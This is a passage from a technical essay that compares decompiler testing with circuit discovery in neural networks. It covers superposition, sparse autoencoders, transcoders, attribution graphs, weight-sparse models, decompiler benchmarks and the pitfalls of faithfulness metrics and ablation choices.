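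The figures for arguments are ten years old and cover only the number of arguments a function takes. They are so low for 64-bit programs because those programs pass arguments in registers, which they also use for many other purposes. DIRTY recovered about three in four types correctly.

A boundary error can produce source code that looks fine and is wrong. Suppose the warehouse program has a function that checks whether the stock data exists and, if not, calls an error routine that ends the program. Since that call never returns, the compiler puts nothing after it, and the next function, which resets the stock count, begins at the next byte. Leaving out stack housekeeping, the instructions might be:

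```
check:  test    rdi, rdi
        jz      bad
        ret
bad:    call    fatal            ; never returns
clear:  mov     dword [count], 0
        ret
```

A decompiler that doesn't know that `fatal` never returns will carry on into `clear` and print:

```c
void sub_401200(void *a1) {
    if (a1 == 0) {
        sub_401050();
        dword_404010 = 0;
    }
}
```

A reader would conclude that the program wipes its stock count whenever the data is missing. In *SoK*'s tests, the same mistake about calls that never return caused 65% of Ghidra's bogus instructions, because the tool went on to decode bytes that weren't code. A wrong type can do similar damage. If a decompiler treated the count in `sub_401130` as unsigned, the test `a2 <= 0` would be false for a count of −1, which would become 4,294,967,295 in C.

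### Why neurons make poor variables

A network's architecture already divides it into heads, layers and neurons, but each of these parts may do several unrelated jobs. Suppose a head raises the logit of "Anna" by 0.5 through one mechanism and lowers it by 0.5 through another. Ablating the head doesn't change the logit, so ACDC would discard the head and both mechanisms with it.

Neurons are smaller, but superposition can mix their meanings too. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

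$$A = (1,\, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two neurons' values with that feature's direction. When only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −½ for B and C, so a component that ignores negative values gets the right answer. When A and B are both present, the results for A and B are only ½ each, so the arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. But either neuron by itself is ambiguous. The first is −½ for both B and C, and the second is 0 both when only A is present and when no feature is. With thousands of neurons, there can be far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons.

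Compilers also reuse storage. A register may hold a price at one point and a loop counter a few instructions later. But it holds only one at a time, and data-flow analysis can usually find where one value replaces the other. In superposition, features can share the same neurons at the same time, so tracking when values change isn't enough to separate them.

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations $x$ from one place in the model, computes a much longer list of features $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

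$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. In the example above, a successful SAE would have three features, one for each direction. People can often recognise what such a feature responds to.

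An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. To explain how one feature leads to another in the next layer, a researcher still has to analyze the MLP between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* notes that an earlier method based on SAE features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

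A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Each feature has a condition that turns it on and a fixed direction that it adds to the output.

Learned features, such as those from SAEs, may be less necessary than they seemed. In the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Using neurons also avoids the error of a learned approximation. But although only a few neurons account for a behaviour in a sparse circuit, each of them could still have several meanings across other kinds of text.

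### How an attribution graph is made

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to trace how a model produces one particular word on one particular prompt. The result is an attribution graph. Their transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the features at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

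$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident.)

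Half is too low for explaining individual answers, so the researchers patch the replacement for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values in the original model. They also add back any difference between the transcoder's reconstruction and the true MLP output as an error term, so the patched version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. An error term is much like a block of assembly that a decompiler can't translate and copies into its C output. The program still behaves correctly, but the block remains unexplained.

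The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. With attention and rescaling fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to the target. A source with activation 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and the contributions add up to the target's total input, before its threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trail that leads back to one stops there.

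Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%, which still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then label features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

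In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed which digit of the answer would change, but assuming that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself didn't reliably predict the new value.

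Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of prompts, according to a summary by Knowledge Atlas. The method has still spread. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* tools work on small open models such as Gemma-2-2b, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

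### Library functions and repeated motifs

Analysts save a lot of time by not reading code they already know. Of the 23 procedures in the compiled "hello world" program, 22 came from the compiler and its libraries. IDA Pro and similar tools keep signatures of common library functions, typically each function's opening bytes with the addresses that vary between programs left blank. When a function matches, the tool labels it with its name, such as `strcpy`, and the analyst can look up what it does instead of working it out.

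Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a network equivalent. They occur in many language models, and GPT-2 small uses them to help detect a repeated name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. But their weights differ from model to model, so researchers have to recognise them by what they do. A common test is to give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of that sequence. At each token in the copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after the matching token in the original.

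Passing the induction test is weaker evidence of what an attention head does than a signature match is for a library function. The bytes of `strcpy` determine what it does on every input, but a head that passes the test may do something else on ordinary text. A researcher who skips over such a head, as an analyst skips over `strcpy`, could miss that other behavior.

Inlining causes trouble in both decompilation and circuit discovery. A compiler may copy a short function into each place that uses it, to avoid the overhead of a call, and then optimise each copy with the surrounding code. The copies no longer match each other or the signature used to recognise the function, and the decompiler prints the same logic many times in different forms. Neural networks also contain copies, because information only moves up through the layers within one forward pass. A model that uses the same operation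 at layer 3 and again at layer 9 must have weights for it at both. A discovery algorithm would list these as unrelated parts.

Learned features can also be near-copies of one another. Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "Digital" in one prompt, each tuned to different capitalisation or contexts. The task was to complete an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and they merged the three. They tried to automate this kind of grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

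Cross-layer transcoders remove some duplication automatically, because one feature can write to many layers, but they can also remove steps that the model actually performs. The 2026 conference paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model of true-or-false logic whose mechanism was known. The transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same output. For example, suppose that layer 1 computes P from the input and layer 2 computes Q from P. A single feature in layer 1 could write both P and Q, and the graph would then show Q coming straight from the input. Anyone relying on the graph would wrongly expect that removing P would leave Q intact. The penalty on active features encourages this, because it is smaller for one feature than for two.

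### Debug builds and sparse models

Developers who expect to study a program can compile it without optimisation and keep the debug symbols, which record names, types and function boundaries. The ordinary symbol table alone helps a lot. With it, IDA Pro found over 99% of function starts in Andriesse and colleagues' tests, even in heavily optimised programs.

OpenAI tried to make networks similarly easy to read by training weight-sparse transformers. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

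To compare circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers and used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit for each. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

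The parts of this circuit have only 41 edges in the whole model, so the researchers think they could have understood it without starting from a particular task. They were less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. This circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a good score on the prompts used to find it.

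Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and it has been difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested how many individual weights have a simple meaning. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, based on the words whose predictions changed most when the weight was set to zero. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and both results held on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of nonzero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no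 short description that worked.

The small circuits may also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but criticized the pruning method used to find them, rather than sparse training. Drori gave the method a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, though the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. All the prompts used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did so, and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of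 the time. Drori set removed signals to zero, where OpenAI had used averages, and suspects that averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits.

A debug build also has the advantage of coming from the same source code as the release version. A sparse model trained from scratch is a different network, which may solve the same task in another way. Simply deleting weights from an existing model doesn't seem to be a substitute for training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in an image-recognising transformer took up 19.8% of its nodes before pruning and about one percentage point more after pruning removed 70% of its weights.

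OpenAI's researchers instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) directly splits the weights of an existing dense model into sparse pieces, which serve as the units of the circuit.

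## How decompilers are tested

Drori exposed the faulty pronoun circuits by trying them on a new kind of prompt. Decompilers need similar scrutiny, because their output can also look right and work on familiar inputs. With known source code as an answer key, researchers have devised a range of tests, from comparing text to demanding the original instructions back. A small example shows how much these tests differ. Suppose a programmer writes the first of these functions and a decompiler returns the second:

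```c
int half(int x) {
    return x / 2;
}

unsigned int sub_401300(unsigned int a1) {
    return a1 / 2;
}
```

In C, dividing −1 by 2 gives 0, because integer division drops the fraction. The second function uses an unsigned integer, which can't be negative, so it reads the same 32 bits as 4,294,967,295 and returns 2,147,483,647. The functions agree except on negative numbers, where they always differ.

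*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this error. The source function checks in turn whether each of five signed numbers is positive. The open-source decompiler angr produced a tidy chain of `if` statements but made all five numbers unsigned, so the function gave wrong answers for negative inputs. Ghidra's version contained awkward expressions such as `return (0 < e) + 4`, but gave the right answer on every test input.

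### Comparing the text

The weakest test measures how closely the decompiled text resembles the original source. For example, edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. The unsigned function would do well on such a measure, because apart from its names it differs only in its types. A correct decompilation that followed the machine code more literally would do worse:

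```c
int sub_401300(int a1) {
    return (a1 + (a1 < 0)) >> 1;
}
```

This version adds 1 to negative numbers and then shifts the bits one place to the right, which is how compilers commonly halve a signed number.

*Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) measured how well similarity predicts correctness for three language-model decompilers for Dart, a programming language for apps. It scored similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares syntax and data flow as well as words. Across 141 tasks, the correlation between the best CodeBLEU score on a task and success on its tests was only 0.22 to 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

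People can do better by judging whether each difference matters. In *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024) examined 235 pairs of original and decompiled functions, using the decompilers Hex-Rays, Ghidra, RetDec and angr. They sorted the defects into 15 main kinds, with 52 categories in all. Correctness issues, such as an extra argument in a call, change what a function does. Readability issues obscure the behaviour without changing it, as when the string `"}\n"` appears as the number 2685. The researchers ignored differences of style, such as brace placement.

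Their examples also show why counting differences from the source is unreliable. In one, the decompiler mistook an array of four-byte integers for an array of single bytes, but compensated by multiplying the index by 4. The resulting code worked, and correcting only the type would break it while making it look more like the source. Judging such cases takes time and some expertise, and trained people don't always agree on which lines have a problem.

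### Compiling the output again

Compiling decompiled code is a quick and objective way to check whether it is valid C. A compiler rejects undeclared variables and impossible type conversions, but it accepts the unsigned function. In Abualazm and colleagues' experiment, only 21.0–23.3% of the Dart programs that compiled passed their tests.

Recompilation rates also depend heavily on how much testers repair or add to the code before compiling it, so they reflect the test procedure as much as the decompiler. In *D-Helix*, Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that the compiler Clang accepted 24.9% of Ghidra's functions unmodified and 72.4% after a program read the error messages and made repairs, such as declaring missing variables. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) report an average of 58.3% for Hex-Rays when they supplied the original program's `#include` lines. Asjad (2026),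 in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, cites an earlier evaluation that put Hex-Rays at 30–50% and other decompilers below 6%.

A language model can also produce code that compiles but doesn't work. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, Hex-Rays left a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` incomplete, and GPT-4o-mini replaced it with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error()`, a function that didn't exist. The compiler only warned about the missing function, because it was building a library and the function might have been defined elsewhere, so the code counted as a success until someone ran it.

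Compiling each function separately misses another kind of error. GPT-4o removed a parameter that a function seemed not to use, which is harmless until the rest of the program calls the function with the old number of arguments. In *SoK: Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language-model decompilers on 45,000 samples from nine processor architectures and found that function-level recompilation rates miss many such errors. They recommend compiling each function together with code that calls it.

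### Running the result

The next step is to run the recompiled code and compare it with the original. Zhibo Liu and Shuai Wang did this in *How Far We Have Come* (2020), the first systematic study of decompiler correctness known to Zou and colleagues. Liu and Wang made variants of randomly generated C programs, decompiled and recompiled these programs, ran them on fixed inputs, and compared checksums of the global variables. A mismatch revealed an error even if the program didn't crash.

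Zou and colleagues point out that this method didn't support records such as the warehouse program's `struct item`, so it couldn't find mistakes in recovering them. They also note that it needed the source code, partly because it used original code to replace any decompiled parts that wouldn't compile. Generated programs are still useful for finding particular kinds of error. *FuzzFlesh* (Gorzynski and Donaldson, 2025) builds programs from random control-flow graphs to find "misdecompilations", where the output is valid code with the wrong meaning.

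Gao and colleagues instead tested decompilers on real software, using 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. They put each decompiled function back into its original program and ran the program on a saved collection of inputs. A function passed if every conditional branch in the entire program went each way the same number of times as in the original. Hex-Rays did best, but only 41.8% of its functions passed, or about 72% of those that recompiled. Its pass rate fell from 52.3% on unoptimised code to 36.1% at the highest optimisation level.

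This method can detect side effects that a test of one function would miss. But it could easily pass the unsigned function, which contains no branches. The error would show up only if the program ran the function on a negative number and the wrong result later changed which branch the program took.

Gao and colleagues also had a language model compare the outputs for readability, with the original source as a reference. MLM, a model specialised in decompilation, had an Elo rating of 1581 against 1162 for Hex-Rays, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 92%. Two human experts agreed well with the automated judge, though they checked only 30 samples. Yet only 20.0% of MLM's functions passed the branch test, 52.2% fewer than for Hex-Rays. GPT-4o, which revised Hex-Rays's output rather than decompiling from scratch, passed on 34.6%, or 17.2% fewer than Hex-Rays. In 2025,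 a reader who chose the clearest output would therefore often have chosen a less accurate one.

Liu, Huang and colleagues found an even larger gap between code that compiles and code that works. They wrote 240 small functions in eight files, and compiled each file in 80 ways by varying the compiler, optimisation level, debug symbols and processor. Five decompilers processed the 640 binaries, and language models then had up to 50 attempts to make each result compile. With the best combination of decompiler and repair model, only 22.3% of the binaries behaved even partly like the original, about 50 percentage points below the share that recompiled. Only 1.2% printed exactly the same output, but this is a strict test, because each file contains 30 functions on average and one mistake can spoil the output. The choice of decompiler changed the success rate by a factor of up to 20, and the choice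 of repair model by a factor of only 1.6, so repair evidently can't make up for information that the decompiler has already lost.

The two benchmarks gave conflicting results on optimisation. In Liu, Huang and colleagues' tests, the decompiled code was least readable but most likely to work at the highest optimisation level, whereas in Gao and colleagues' tests, pass rates were lowest at that level. The benchmarks used different programs and definitions of success, so neither result supports a general claim about how optimisation affects decompilers.

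Even with realistic programs, a test checks behavior only on the inputs it uses. *Decaf* includes a function that splits a number into two factors as close together as possible. One decompiled version stops at the first number whose square exceeds the input, without checking that it divides the input evenly. For 12, both versions return 4 and 3. For 10, the original returns 5 and 2, but the decompiled version returns 4 and 2.

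### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Symbolic comparison looks for an input on which the two versions differ, instead of relying on a person to choose it. D-Helix treats a function's arguments as unknowns, follows the paths through the code, and builds a formula for the return value. It does this for both the original and the recompiled function, then asks a solver whether any input satisfies

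$$f_{\text{original}}(x) \neq f_{\text{recompiled}}(x).$$

For the halving functions, the solver could answer with $x = -1$.

Zou and colleagues ran D-Helix on 2,004 binaries and object files, from which Ghidra and angr decompiled about 93,000 functions. Many of these wouldn't compile even after repairs, and the analysis failed on some others, leaving about 52,500 to compare. D-Helix flagged 4,515 of these (8.6%) as wrong. The researchers identified 25 distinct bugs in the two decompilers, 17 of them previously unknown. One of Ghidra's errors turned `x < 128` into `x < -128`.

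D-Helix can also help locate the cause of a decompilation error. Ghidra has 151 heuristic rules for producing readable code, and they may interact, so mistakes can be hard for its developers to trace. D-Helix switches rules on and off until the two versions agree. This automatically identified the causes of seven bugs.

To finish in a reasonable time, D-Helix simplifies what it analyses. If a function takes too long, D-Helix follows each branch at most twice, so it can miss an error that appears on a loop's hundredth pass. It replaces calls to other functions with a made-up calculation on their arguments. It also compares only return values, so it would miss the signed-number error in a function that stored its result in memory instead of returning it. D-Helix checks the decompiler's output against the decompiler's own intermediate representation, which may already contain mistakes from disassembly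 or lifting. A finding of "equivalent" is therefore weaker than a machine-checked proof, which has to account for every case its theorem covers.

### Getting the original instructions back

Matching decompilation avoids most of these problems. The tester compiles the recovered source and checks whether it produces the same instructions as the original. With optimisation, the two halving functions compile to different code:

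```
half:   mov  eax, edi        sub_401300:  mov  eax, edi
        shr  eax, 31                      shr  eax, 1
        add  eax, edi                     ret
        sar  eax, 1
        ret
```

The extra instructions on the left add 1 to negative numbers before halving them. Comparing the instructions reveals this difference without any test inputs. If the instructions match, both versions behave the same on every input.

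Kevin Burk and colleagues used this standard in *Decomperson* (2022), a study of how people decompile programs by hand. According to Abusabha and Hwang, participants revised their source code with immediate feedback until it compiled to the original bytes, which Burk and colleagues called "perfect decompilation". Participants therefore had a clear stopping point, whereas names and layout can be improved indefinitely. Schulte and colleagues automated the search with BED, a system that combined pieces of human-written code and kept the combinations whose compiled bytes came closest to the target.

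Decaf uses a language model to propose many versions of a function, compiles them all, and has a second model choose the one whose instructions look most likely to be equivalent to the original. On a set of real, optimised functions with their names removed, 83.9% of its choices passed the tests and 70.9% matched the original byte for byte, compared with 26.0% and 19.1% for the best previous neural decompiler. The functions that passed without matching may be correct code that compiles differently, or may fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

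A near match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. When Decaf's developers compared the bytes, the faulty factoring function and a correct version were exactly the same distance from the original. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a decompiled function that tested whether numbers were divisible by 3 or 5 instead of 11 or 13. Its instructions were almost identical to the original's, apart from the constants that the compiler uses to test for divisibility.

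Exact matching also requires the original compiler, usually with the right version and settings. If an analyst compiled the correct `half` without optimisation, the output would not match the five instructions on the left. A failed match therefore doesn't show that the decompiled code is wrong. Decaf's test functions were all compiled with a known version of GCC, but someone studying malware rarely knows which compiler and version produced it.

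Echo addresses this by predicting the compiler settings along with the source code, then using any remaining differences to correct its prediction. In one case, the recompiled code copied a character into a larger register as a signed number, while the original copied it as unsigned, so Echo changed the type. On average, Echo found 2.43 times as many exact matches as the best competing method. On the Mirai malware, it matched 2.75 times as many functions as GPT-5.6. An exact match can differ from the original in specific memory addresses, but each call must go to the right function.

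A match guarantees less about the source code than about the instructions. It can't show that the names are right, or that the types are right where they don't affect the instructions. If the recovered source relies on undefined behavior in C, it may also behave differently with another compiler.

### The trouble with counting gotos

Matching doesn't guarantee readability either, so decompiler developers have needed other ways to measure it. One popular measure was the number of `goto` statements, which make a reader jump around the code. Like dcc, some later decompilers printed a `goto` wherever the control flow didn't fit their patterns. In 2015, Khaled Yakdan and colleagues introduced DREAM, which removed every `goto`. Dramko and colleagues note that it did so partly by duplicating code.

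Programmers often use `goto` deliberately, for example to share the code that cleans up after an error:

```c
    if (!read_stock(f)) goto fail;
    if (!check_stock(f)) goto fail;
    return 1;
fail:
    close_file(f);
    return 0;
```

A decompiler can remove both jumps by copying the last two lines to each place that needs them:

```c
    if (!read_stock(f)) { close_file(f); return 0; }
    if (!check_stock(f)) { close_file(f); return 0; }
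    return 1;
```

Here the result is easy to read, and DREAM's developers found that their approach helped readers. If the cleanup routine were long, though, the reader would have to check whether the copies were identical. The second version also gets a perfect score for having no gotos, although the programmer's original code had two.

Zion Leonahenahe Basque and colleagues challenged this measure in 2024 with SAILR. They showed that real source code contains gotos, and judged a decompiler by how closely the control flow of its output resembled the source rather than by how few gotos it printed. According to Asjad's account, they traced the unwanted gotos to about nine compiler transformations. A decompiler that undoes those transformations can remove the gotos the compiler introduced and keep the ones the programmer wrote.

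Counting gotos was a reasonable way to find badly structured code, but it became misleading once developers designed decompilers to eliminate gotos. Searches for the smallest circuit carry a similar risk, as Drori's results show. Similarity to the source code is a better target for decompilers, though an imperfect one, because programmers sometimes write code that is hard to read.

### What most studies measure

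Most research on machine-learning decompilers doesn't use the stricter tests. Shimane and colleagues recorded the evidence in 116 studies that propose or modify such decompilers. A study can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Evidence | Studies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Individual items match a reference, such as a type or name | 89 | whether the whole function works |
| The output resembles a reference text | 37 | whether the differences change its behaviour |
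| The output behaves correctly when run | 25 | inputs outside the tests |
| People or language models judge the output | 21 | errors the judges don't notice |
| A compiler or other tool accepts the output | 18 | what the code does when it runs |
| The output helps with a later task, such as finding vulnerabilities | 16 | its value for other tasks |
| The output passes a formal check of structure or equivalence | 6 | anything the checker doesn't model |

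Item-by-item matching is often appropriate. Changing a variable's name doesn't affect a program's behaviour, so running the program can't test predicted names, and comparing them with the developer's names is sensible. But a high score on names or types doesn't show that the decompiled program is correct, since a single wrong type broke the halving function.

Studies are also hard to compare. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in just over 20 recent papers on recovering source code with language models. Even when two studies report "accuracy", one may be counting correct function boundaries and the other correct variable types.

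### Working rules

Researchers have learned to report correctness and readability separately, and preferably to check correctness first. Asjad describes D-LiFT, a 2025 system that gives credit for readability only if the code passes an accuracy check. Under this rule, angr's tidy but incorrect version of the five-number function would score nothing.

Benchmarks can also contain errors. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) examined all 6.56 million functions in ExeBench, a standard benchmark, and found nine kinds of fault. Some tests depended on information that compilation normally removes, so a decompiler could fail them without making an avoidable error. Supplying the missing information raised the success rate of GPT 6 Sol by up to 26.5% on the affected functions. Decaf's developers also found that ExeBench's original functions often failed to produce the benchmark's recorded outputs. They reran each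 function twice to get reliable outputs and exclude programs whose results changed between runs.

A test should also withhold clues that a real analyst wouldn't have. When Abualazm and colleagues removed descriptive names and related hints from their Dart tasks, their model solved 7 of the 154 tasks instead of 42. A model can guess what a function called `isPalindrome` does without analysing the instructions. It may also have memorised well-known functions from its training data, which is a reason to include newly written programs.

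One run isn't enough to test a method that involves chance. On another set of tasks, Abualazm and colleagues ran the same model five times with different random seeds. It solved an average of 4.8 tasks per run. It solved 15 tasks at least once, but only one in all five runs. The average was low but fairly informative, whereas which tasks the model solved in any single run depended mostly on luck.

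*Bin2Wrong* (2025) recommends varying the test programs' source constructs, compilers, optimisation levels and file formats together, because an error may appear in only one combination. Kohli and colleagues found that language-model decompilers did worse on Thumb-2, an instruction set common in small embedded devices, than on the standard architectures that most studies use.

Finally, researchers should test the checker before relying on it. Asjad committed in advance to an equivalence checker that did not distinguish correct from incorrect code on the study's inputs, so three of the planned hypotheses could not be tested. Trying the checker first on a few known errors, such as the unsigned version of `half`, would have revealed the problem.

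## How circuits are tested

Circuit researchers mainly test a circuit by running it, much as decompiler researchers run recompiled code. The usual measure is normalised faithfulness, which MIB plots against circuit size. It is the circuit's score minus the fully ablated model's, divided by the full model's score minus the fully ablated model's. Subtracting the ablated score means a circuit gets no credit for what the model would get right with everything ablated. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and 50% with everything ablated. A circuit that answers 70% correctly has a faithfulness of 20/40, or 0.5, although it gets 78% as many answers right as the full model.

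The faithfulness fraction is unreliable when the full and ablated models have similar scores. If they score 4.0 and 3.9, a change of 0.1 in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by 1. Seth and colleagues' software marks such results as invalid instead of printing a number.

### Averages that hide failures

A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.9 without matching the model on any prompt. Suppose that on every IOI prompt, the right name leads the wrong one by 4.0 in the full model and by 0 with everything ablated. If a circuit produces a lead of 7.2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average lead is 3.6, so its faithfulness is 0.9. But its lead is nearly twice the model's on half of the prompts, and it favors neither name on the rest.

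Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. The circuit matched GPT-2 small fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Ratios that large can arise when the full model's lead is close to zero.

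The result also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 0.5 and 7.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Both pairs average 4, so averaging first gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 400% and 80%, which average 240%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got much higher figures for the same circuit.

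Decompiler benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because they count a function as correct only if it passes all its tests, so an answer that is too high on one input can't cancel out one that is too low on another.

### Decompiler tests and their counterparts

Most of the tests for decompilers have some equivalent for circuits, though two have none.

| Test of a decompiler | Closest test of a circuit | Where the two differ |
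|---|---|---|
| Compare the output with the source text | Compare the edges with those of a known circuit | Circuits with few edges in common can behave alike |
| Compile the output | None | Practically any selection of edges will run |
| Run the output and compare results | Measure faithfulness | The circuit needs substitute signals from outside |
| Put one function back into the original program | Replace a component with a hand-built version | This requires an explanation of the component, not just a list of edges |
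| Ask a solver for an input that gives different results | Search for prompts on which circuit and model disagree | The search covers only some of the possible prompts |
| Match the original instructions | None | No compiler turns an explanation into the trained weights |
| Ask readers how clear the output is | Count the edges | A small circuit can still be hard to understand |

The substitute signals in the third row cause the most trouble. Running a circuit with everything else ablated is like recompiling a fragment of a program whose other functions are missing. The tester has to write a stand-in, or stub, for each missing function. Suppose the fragment is this one:

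```c
int cost_in_cents(int units) {
    return units * cents_per_unit();
}
```

Suppose a fragment is a perfect decompilation but calls a missing function that always returns 250. A stub that returns 0 will make every answer 0, while a stub that returns a value recorded during another run will make every answer right. But if the price depends on the customer, the recorded value may also be wrong.

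Zero ablation corresponds to the first stub, and patching from another prompt corresponds to the second. Niels and Iván describe the same effect in a network in a blog post on circuit metrics. If components outside the circuit together produce the same nonzero signal on every prompt, the circuit is likely to look very bad under zero ablation and very good under patching.

The stub therefore helps define the task. GPT-2 small has to determine that a name should come next before it can choose between "Anna" and "Paul". As Miller and colleagues explain, a stub of zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the components that supply it. A stub of averages over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name.

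### How far the stub moves the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single edges, what they replaced the original signal with, and whether they replaced it at every word or only at some. Some ablated the circuit itself instead of everything outside it.

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They ablated whole heads at specific word positions, replacing each head's output with an average. Miller and colleagues ablated single edges instead, which matched the circuit Wang and colleagues had described more closely than the other versions did, and the typical score was well over 100%. Scores tended to fall when they used signals from individual prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at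 every word. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had started with another procedure.

The same problem affects networks whose mechanism is fully known. It explains why ACDC did well with zeros but badly with patching on Conmy and colleagues' two Tracr transformers. One computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses only the position of each character from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching leaves them unchanged and the edge that carries them seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros removes the position information, which shows that the edge is essential.

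Conmy and colleagues' answer key included that edge, which is correct for zero ablation but not for patching. This fault in the test caused ACDC's poor result. When Miller and colleagues used a key that suited patching, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

### Tests that a circuit can fail

A faithfulness of 0.9 doesn't come with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three statistical tests with a definite result:

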